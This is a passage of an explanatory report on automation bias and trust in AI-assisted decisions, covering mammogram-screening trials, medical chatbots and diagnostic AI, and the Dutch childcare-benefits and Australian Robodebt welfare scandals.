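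To see why the second mistake matters, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. That raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The AI then reports a raised risk because of the same shadow. A radiologist who counts this report as new evidence of equal strength will triple the odds again to 9 to 9, or a 50% chance, even though the report added no information. If the AI had detected something the radiologist missed, its report would have been new evidence, and the radiologist would probably have given it too little weight.

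Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the AI or a radiologist read each case alone than to have a radiologist combine the AI's advice with their own judgment.

MASAI only partly fits this conclusion, because the software both sorted the mammograms and advised the radiologists through its scores and marks. The trial can't show how much the sorting and the advice each contributed. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones. That works well if the scores are right, but if the software gives a low score to a mammogram with a cancer on it, the woman loses her second reader and the score leads the remaining one to expect no cancer.

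### When the software is wrong

Experimenters have deliberately given readers bad advice to see how they respond. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

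This is strong evidence of automation bias, but it overstates the harm from using such a tool. The drop is measured against performance with correct advice, which may be better than performance with no advice. A product that was wrong on 30% of cases might also not stay in use for long.

Experience seems to protect readers to varying degrees. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI tool had sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers found no aneurysm in 19 of 30 such readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers found none in 19 of 30 both times. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because the study had so few readers and the experts in the mammogram study were not immune. Warnings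 may not be enough either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Trainees' accounts suggest that a reader can accept AI advice without looking at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI output showed them something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

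Real software may also become less accurate over time, for example when a hospital installs a new scanner. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice that supposedly came from an AI with 96% accuracy. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

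Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At the start, they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Later they did better than the failing AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes, but they did worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. Recording their own answer before seeing the AI's made no overall difference. Those who did became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have blamed themselves for some of the disagreement.

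Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly whether anything about it had changed. The experiment was artificial in that few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and the sound in the last block did not match the picture on the screen, which may have confused people. But participants had no patients waiting, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

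In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies cite the mammogram experiment and note that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a human and an AI will catch each other's errors. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and manufacturers share the job of detecting failures. A radiologist sees one image at a time, but a hospital can look for trends across thousands. In MASAI, 7.2% of mammograms received the top score. If that share suddenly fell to 3% or rose to 15%, the hospital would have good reason to investigate, even if no reader had noticed anything wrong.

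### The EDITH trial

A larger trial began recruiting in England in November 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It is called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), describes three ways of reading, which the researchers will allocate at random to whole clinic days:

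- **Standard reading:** two experts read each mammogram without AI.
- **AI as second reader:** one expert reads the mammogram, then the AI looks for cancers that the expert might have missed.
- **AI sorting:** the AI rates the mammogram first. One expert reads it if the risk is low, and two read it if the risk is high.

If the readers disagree about a recall, a further expert or a panel decides. An AI second reader can therefore send a woman's case for another look but cannot recall her by itself. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, in an earlier Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In the sorting group, cases with very high scores will always go to the further expert or panel, so an ordinary reader will not be able to dismiss them, as readers could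 in MASAI.

The researchers will count each AI method as a worthwhile improvement in detection if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard reading. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, a method that just met both standards would find 220 more cancers and recall 440 more women, about 220 of whom would not have cancer.

Researchers should learn several things from EDITH that they could not learn from MASAI. Each screening centre will use one of several AI products, and the researchers will compare results by ethnicity, income and breast density. They will also examine whether readers' performance changes with experience and time on the task, which may show whether automation bias builds up during a long session. But the first main analysis will come before data on interval cancers are available. British women normally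 wait three years between screenings, longer than Swedish women, so a missed cancer has more time to grow.

### What women and radiologists accept

Of the 106,106 women who came for screening in MASAI, only 172 (0.2%) opted out. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rest favoured using AI, because the researchers included women automatically unless they declined, and some may not have read the information. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the women who stayed in did not agree to let software decide alone.

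Screening programmes may next ask whether radiologists need to read every scan. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian analysis of past 3D mammograms that estimated the effect of having radiologists read only the scans that software rated as high risk. This would have cut their reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A woman whose cancer was missed would have had no human reader to hold responsible.

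Radiologists' representatives want help with the workload but do not expect AI to solve the staff shortage. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment for EDITH but warned that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The charity Prevent Breast Cancer also sees great potential in AI and says trained clinicians will still be necessary.

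Women invited to join the EDITH trial can ask for two experts to read their mammograms without AI. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that the AI has proved as accurate as a human expert, and that human experts will make the final decisions. Women who stay in the trial will not find out whether AI helped to read their mammograms. The researchers plan to ask some of those who opt out why they did so. Their answers could show whether they doubt the software's accuracy, worry about their data or just prefer a human reader.

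## Medical advice: accuracy and empathy from chatbots and doctors

A patient who sees a doctor after months of exhaustion needs an accurate diagnosis. The patient also has to discuss private matters, such as drinking or low mood, and may have to accept an unpleasant treatment on the doctor's word. Most patients expect the doctor to listen, put their interests first, and see them again if the treatment fails. Relational trust therefore matters more here than in breast screening, where women rarely meet the people who read their mammograms.

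### Why people resist medical AI

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) tested whether people would accept care from a machine. In one experiment, they offered business students a free stress assessment and said the provider had been right in 82–85% of past cases. About 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor, but about 26% did when it was a computer. In another, people were willing to pay less for care if a computer provided it.

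Longoni and colleagues proposed that people resist medical AI because of *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that a machine is less able than a person to account for one's own characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, asked participants about care for somebody else, or had the AI only support a human's decision.

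Participants apparently saw themselves as exceptions and everyone else as typical. If they had only thought that AI handled unusual patients badly, they should have worried about strangers too, who are just as unusual on average.

The worry still has some basis. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* describes an experiment in which MIT researchers added typos, extra spaces and colourful language to patients' messages. These differences in writing style had nothing to do with the patients' illnesses, but they made medical language models more likely to wrongly tell sick people to look after themselves instead of seeing a doctor. The problem seemed worse for women.

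How strong the resistance is depends on what people know about accuracy. In three of the 2019 experiments, participants chose between two providers for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker operation. The first provider was always human, and the second was either human or a computer. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better*, pointed out that participants on average preferred the computer when they knew it was better. Its mean score was between 4.64 and 5.25 when it was slightly better than the human, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much better.

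Longoni and colleagues had emphasised a different comparison, in which people favoured a better computer less strongly than they favoured an equally superior human. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), they replied that resistance is one consideration among several and that higher accuracy can outweigh it. The two sides therefore agree about most of the data. But patients rarely see their own doctor's success rate, let alone a computer's for comparison.

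A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants supports both parts of this explanation. According to MIT Sloan's press release *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people tend to prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need to be personal. The release gives skin cancer as a case where patients often prefer a doctor to a more accurate machine. That fits poorly with the skin cancer experiment above, where participants preferred the more accurate computer.

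### Chatbots that sound kinder than doctors

Patients might also prefer doctors because they expect more sympathy from them. However, a chatbot can easily write sympathetic sentences. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on the public forum Reddit. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 79% of comparisons, and rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

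The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were volunteers replying to strangers. Their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's. The raters were also not the patients who had asked the questions. Still, the study shows that a text can seem caring to experienced readers even if it was written without any concern for the patient.

In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and then sent them a reply. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies from other participants did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

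*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but participants found those labeled as human more empathetic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also found it less empathetic.

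The effect extends to medical advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, and were less willing to follow it.

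This isn't necessarily prejudice, even though the words were identical, because a reader can reasonably treat the same words differently depending on who sends them. If a doctor writes "this must be frightening for you", the patient has some evidence that the doctor has noticed the fear and may chase a late test result or phone next week. The same sentence from a chatbot is no evidence of that, because the chatbot would write it to anyone with similar symptoms and nobody has committed to doing anything. If patients value empathy partly as a sign that someone cares, better wording can't replace that sign. Philosophers who base trust on goodwill or commitment would expect this result.

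Some benefits of an empathetic reply don't depend on anyone caring. A frightened patient may benefit from a clear explanation, or from being able to ask the same question repeatedly without annoying anybody, and a chatbot can provide both. Doctors also sometimes say kind things out of habit. Their advantage is more that they can make a promise to the patient and keep it than what they feel at that moment.

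A clinic could try to have both by sending the chatbot's words under the doctor's name, but the patient would then take the message as evidence of attention the doctor never gave. The practice may also stop working once patients suspect that AI writes the letters. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that they will then find less comfort even in letters a doctor wrote.

### Doctors working with a chatbot

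*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of whether a chatbot helps doctors to diagnose. The trial used GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors earned credit for the possible diagnoses they listed, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

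The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the plausible effect ranged from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, they didn't test any of these explanations.

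*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested whether changing how clinicians and a chatbot worked together would fix the problem. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the chatbot then set out where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians averaged 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual tools. The chatbot alone scored 90%. Working with the chatbot in this way helped the clinicians, but the trial showed no sign of complementarity, since the pair did no better than the chatbot alone.

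GPT-4 also helped doctors decide what to do after a diagnosis, a question that often has no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6 percentage points higher than those without it. People who know less about medicine may gain more from a chatbot. Among 68 medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), those with a chatbot chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a chatbot were right, compared with none of the others.

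These gains don't show that the students had become better at diagnosis. A student who copies a correct answer from the chatbot gets the same mark as one who understands it, but wouldn't notice if the answer were wrong. Automation bias among radiologists suggests that such unnoticed errors could be a serious problem.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors and GPT-4 received written cases that already contained the relevant facts. With real patients, doctors have to gather those facts themselves, and much of their skill lies in deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft published a study of this process in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

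Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

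Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for errors.

字母榜's *顶刊给"AI医生"正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, recounts a case from the study. A patient had weak legs, frequent falls, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague diagnosis that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's past gastric bypass and low-fruit diet. It suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed. People who worry about uniqueness neglect expect machines to miss personal details like these.

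In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The emergency result matters more for most patients, because few of them have a disease unusual enough to be written up in a medical journal.

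The comparison favours the machine in some ways. The doctors were generalists working alone, not specialists working together, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes. A family doctor would normally refer these patients to someone else. The simulated patients also answered questions in clinical language. Even so, the choice of cases alone can't explain a gap of 33 points on typical emergencies, and the gap makes an unaided doctor look like a poor standard for diagnosis. The study didn't test doctors who could use MAI-DxO, so it can't show whether they would have improved its answers or made them worse.

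### From simulated patients to real ones

Accuracy can be lost in conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 members of the British public a description of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important facts or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Newer models probably ask better questions, but a patient may still not think to mention an operation from ten years ago.

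Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging when a clinician stays in charge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on almost 40,000 visits to a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes and warned them about possible mistakes, which they could correct or leave. Doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study.

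In this arrangement, the machine reviews the person's work, reversing the usual human oversight. It suits a busy clinic, where the clinician hears the patient's story first and the tool interrupts only if something looks wrong.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a medical AI system from Google could help general cardiologists with harder problems. The cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients who might have inherited heart disease, with or without the AI. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had used AI preferred the assisted ones in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted ones in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Such specialists are scarce, so for many patients the realistic alternative to a generalist with AI is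 a generalist without help.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says that the system will first judge how urgently people in the emergency waiting room need care. This should show how well it works with patients who ramble, forget things or are in too much pain to explain.

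### Dividing diagnosis from care

These results suggest a division of labour in which the AI makes the diagnosis, while the doctor explains it, decides on treatment with the patient and takes responsibility for the result. Each would then do what they seem better at. This should also reduce resistance to the AI, since people accepted AI that supported a human's decision. In NYU Stern's summary of the 2019 research, Bonezzi recommends that physicians "verify and endorse" what the AI proposes.

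However, the two parts are hard to separate. A diagnosis depends on what the patient reveals, and someone ashamed of their drinking may admit it only to a doctor they have known for years, or perhaps only to a machine. Treatment depends on the diagnosis and how certain it is. A singer deciding whether to risk throat surgery will ask how likely the lump is to be cancer and what else it could be. A doctor who can only repeat the AI's answer isn't much help with that decision.

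Endorsement is also a problem, because a doctor who is less accurate than the AI can't always verify its answer. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 patients in 100 correctly, an AI system diagnoses 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right about 72 patients, only the AI about 18, only the doctor about 8, and neither about 2. If they rarely make the same wrong diagnosis, one that both reached separately is almost certainly right. A doctor who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's can therefore tell the patient that their agreement is evidence for the diagnosis, while one who read the AI's answer first and found it convincing has much less to add. In practice, agreement is weaker evidence than in this example, because a case that is hard for the doctor is often hard for the AI too.

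Among the 28 patients on whom the AI and the doctor disagree, the AI is right more than twice as often. Without a specific reason to doubt the AI, the doctor can't honestly present their own diagnosis as the more likely one. But a doctor, unlike a bail court, can often do another test. Few doctors would think of scurvy, but any doctor can order a vitamin C test, read the result, and then vouch for the diagnosis, whoever thought of it. For conditions with no decisive test, such as migraine or depression, an honest doctor may have to say that they and the AI suspected different things, and that the patient's response to treatment will help settle the question.

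A doctor who is no better than the AI at diagnosis can still vouch for other things. They can check that the AI had the right facts about the patient, find out how it has performed on similar patients, and make sure the treatment fits what the patient wants from life. They can also promise to see the patient again and to change course if the treatment fails. A patient could rightly feel betrayed if the doctor broke these commitments. But like the loan officer who signs a refusal, the doctor needs enough time and authority to reject the AI's advice.

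Doctors may worry that patients will trust them less if they admit to using AI. In Kim, Draper and colleagues' *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a simulated university adviser planned courses for 77 people. When the adviser got the schedule right, consulting an AI made no significant difference to how expert, honest or caring they seemed. People thought the adviser less expert when the adviser asked the AI to check the schedule and it found a mistake than when the adviser got it right alone. Course planning matters less than illness, and with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The lower ratings for advice from a doctor working with AI suggest that openness may well reduce patients' trust. But a patient deciding whether to have surgery needs to know where the diagnosis came from, even if they trust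 it less.

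## Welfare fraud: automated accusations in the Netherlands and Australia

A patient and a doctor both want to find any mistake in an AI's diagnosis. A welfare agency that uses software to detect fraud has less reason to look for its own mistakes, because every accusation seems to save money. The people it accuses are often poor, had no say in the choice of software, and may have to start repaying a debt while they dispute it.

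Two such programmes went badly wrong, though their designs were nearly opposite. In the Netherlands, a model chose which childcare benefit claims to check, and officials decided what to do about them. In Australia, a programme known as Robodebt calculated the debts, and the government removed most of the human checks. The Dutch families did not fare much better than the Australians, which suggests that having an official make the decision did not protect them.

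### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who work or study can claim an allowance for most of their childcare costs. They receive it in advance, and the tax office decides afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax office used a *risk classification model* to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without a programmer specifying each change. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

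Officials did not know why an application had received a high risk score. If they had known that the declared hours looked too long, for example, they could have checked the hours and closed the file. Instead, they had to search the whole application for a reason, and probably expected to find one.

The model used applicants' Dutch citizenship status as an input, according to Amnesty research reported by DutchNews.nl (2021). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office had been up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement as parents of Dutch descent (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

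For two decades, the tax office also kept secret blacklists on which officials recorded both credible and unsubstantiated signs of fraud. According to a Politico story in the AI Incident Database, being on a blacklist raised a parent's risk score, and people could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. One official's hunch could therefore raise the risk score that another official received from the model.

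The checks were ruinous mainly because the tax office demanded the whole year's allowance back if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,800 of their €2,000 share. Reducing the allowance in proportion to the missing €200 would have cost them about €167, but they had to repay all €10,000. The tax office believed that the law required full repayment, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019. The tax office also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it believed had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

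Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that in 2012 the Dutch tax office told Chermaine Leysner, a student with three young children, to repay her allowance going back to 2008, a total of more than €100,000. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, most of them from low-income families, of fraud.

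In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the treatment of these parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing data on applicants' dual nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

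### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. It used fixed rules and matched data from two agencies, so most people would not call it artificial intelligence. Australians on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as they earned more. The tax office knew what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

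Suppose a casual worker is employed by a shop from July to June, the Australian tax year, but has shifts only until December. The worker earns $26,000 (this and all later amounts in the Australian case are in Australian dollars) and claims benefit once the shifts stop. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

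| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings according to the average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the worker received | None | $550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not relevant, as there was no claim | $100 |

The worker reported their income correctly every fortnight and owes nothing. Robodebt would have calculated an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. Many people also had to pay a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $6,435.

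Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work. A federal judge, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634*, wrote that the problem should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

Officials had used averages before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, selected from the official inquiry's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, shows how the work changed. Compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and, if necessary, get information from the employer. They reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies from each year. Robodebt initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, and the government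 wanted as little human involvement as possible. Recipients now had to prove their earnings from up to five years earlier, though nobody had warned them at the time to keep records.

The inquiry, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. According to the summary in its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging as Robodebt used it gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A pilot had suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but officials went ahead. Holmes also found dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis, and knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving demands.

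According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly $2,000 each.

### What the software did and what people did

The model affected which families Dutch tax officials investigated, and the repayment rule determined how much those families lost. If the tax office had chosen claims to check by lottery, the selection would not have directed officials towards foreign parents, but any family with a small gap in its receipts would still have owed a year's allowance. Families could also face repayment demands without the model. Leysner received the demand in 2012, before the tax office introduced the model, and officials also investigated all the customers of some childminding agencies that they suspected of fraud.

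In Australia, a clerk with a calculator would have got the same false debt from the same average, only more slowly. At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed about 43 years to process the first 866,857 cases, and some of them would surely have noticed that the debts were wrong. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could do, rather than the machine. She is mostly right, but software let the government apply one bad judgement to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had to look at a single file.

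In both countries, people inside the system noticed the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on this advice. That year an Australian welfare officer told a journalist that the debts were often wrong, and that staff were not allowed to check them against evidence the person had already supplied, such as payslips. Some later versions of Robodebt involved more staff, according to BTW Media, but extra staff can't do much to correct errors if they have to ignore that evidence.

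Outside checks did not work either. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, recalls warning about averaging in 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, but the departments withheld legal advice that cast doubt on the programme. A tribunal ruled against averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so officials could cancel one debt and keep issuing others calculated in the same way.

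### Compensation up to 2026

The Dutch government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and more to those who had lost more. Officials had completed nearly all the full assessments by the end of 2025, according to the government letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Compensation for additional losses is much slower. In September 2026, one foundation that handles these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

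In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and compensated them, reportedly at a cost of at least €600 million. The ministry will not ask for the money back. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and that the mistake delayed help for real victims. The ministry, which had earlier disbelieved honest parents, now accepted claims too easily, and both times it did not listen to its own staff.

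In October 2026, the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the procedures and deadlines for municipal support (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). But on 2 December the Council of State concluded that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on parents' actual losses, so it will keep giving the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, the standard two weeks (Raad van State, 2026, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*). The cost of the affair to the state may also grow. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, as three members of parliament noted in questions to the government (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

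Australia cancelled the debts based on averaging, promised to refund what it had collected, and paid another $112 million to settle a class action in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In September parliament passed a law to protect the new payments from tax and income tests. The government expected to pay them before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

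### Who took the blame

A common argument for human decision-makers is that somebody must answer for a mistake. Two theories predict different ways that automation will interfere with this accountability.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot fully do either. If it causes harm, it may be unfair to blame anyone, and society must either accept this or stop using such machines.

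The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot switched off and left confused pilots to fly the plane by hand.

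Robodebt had no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because it did not learn and its false debts could have been predicted with simple arithmetic. The Dutch model comes closer, because it may be impossible to establish why it gave a particular family a high score. But it was officials who chose to include nationality, withheld the reasons for the scores and enforced the repayment rule. A better explanation is what political scientists call the *problem of many hands*, which also occurs in organisations without computers. So many people contribute to a result that each can plausibly say someone else was responsible.

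Junior officials had to administer these programmes and deal with the people harmed by them. Elish's theory predicts that these officials would take the blame, but formal blame in Australia mostly went to people above them. A taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible for Robodebt, accounted for 12 of the breaches.

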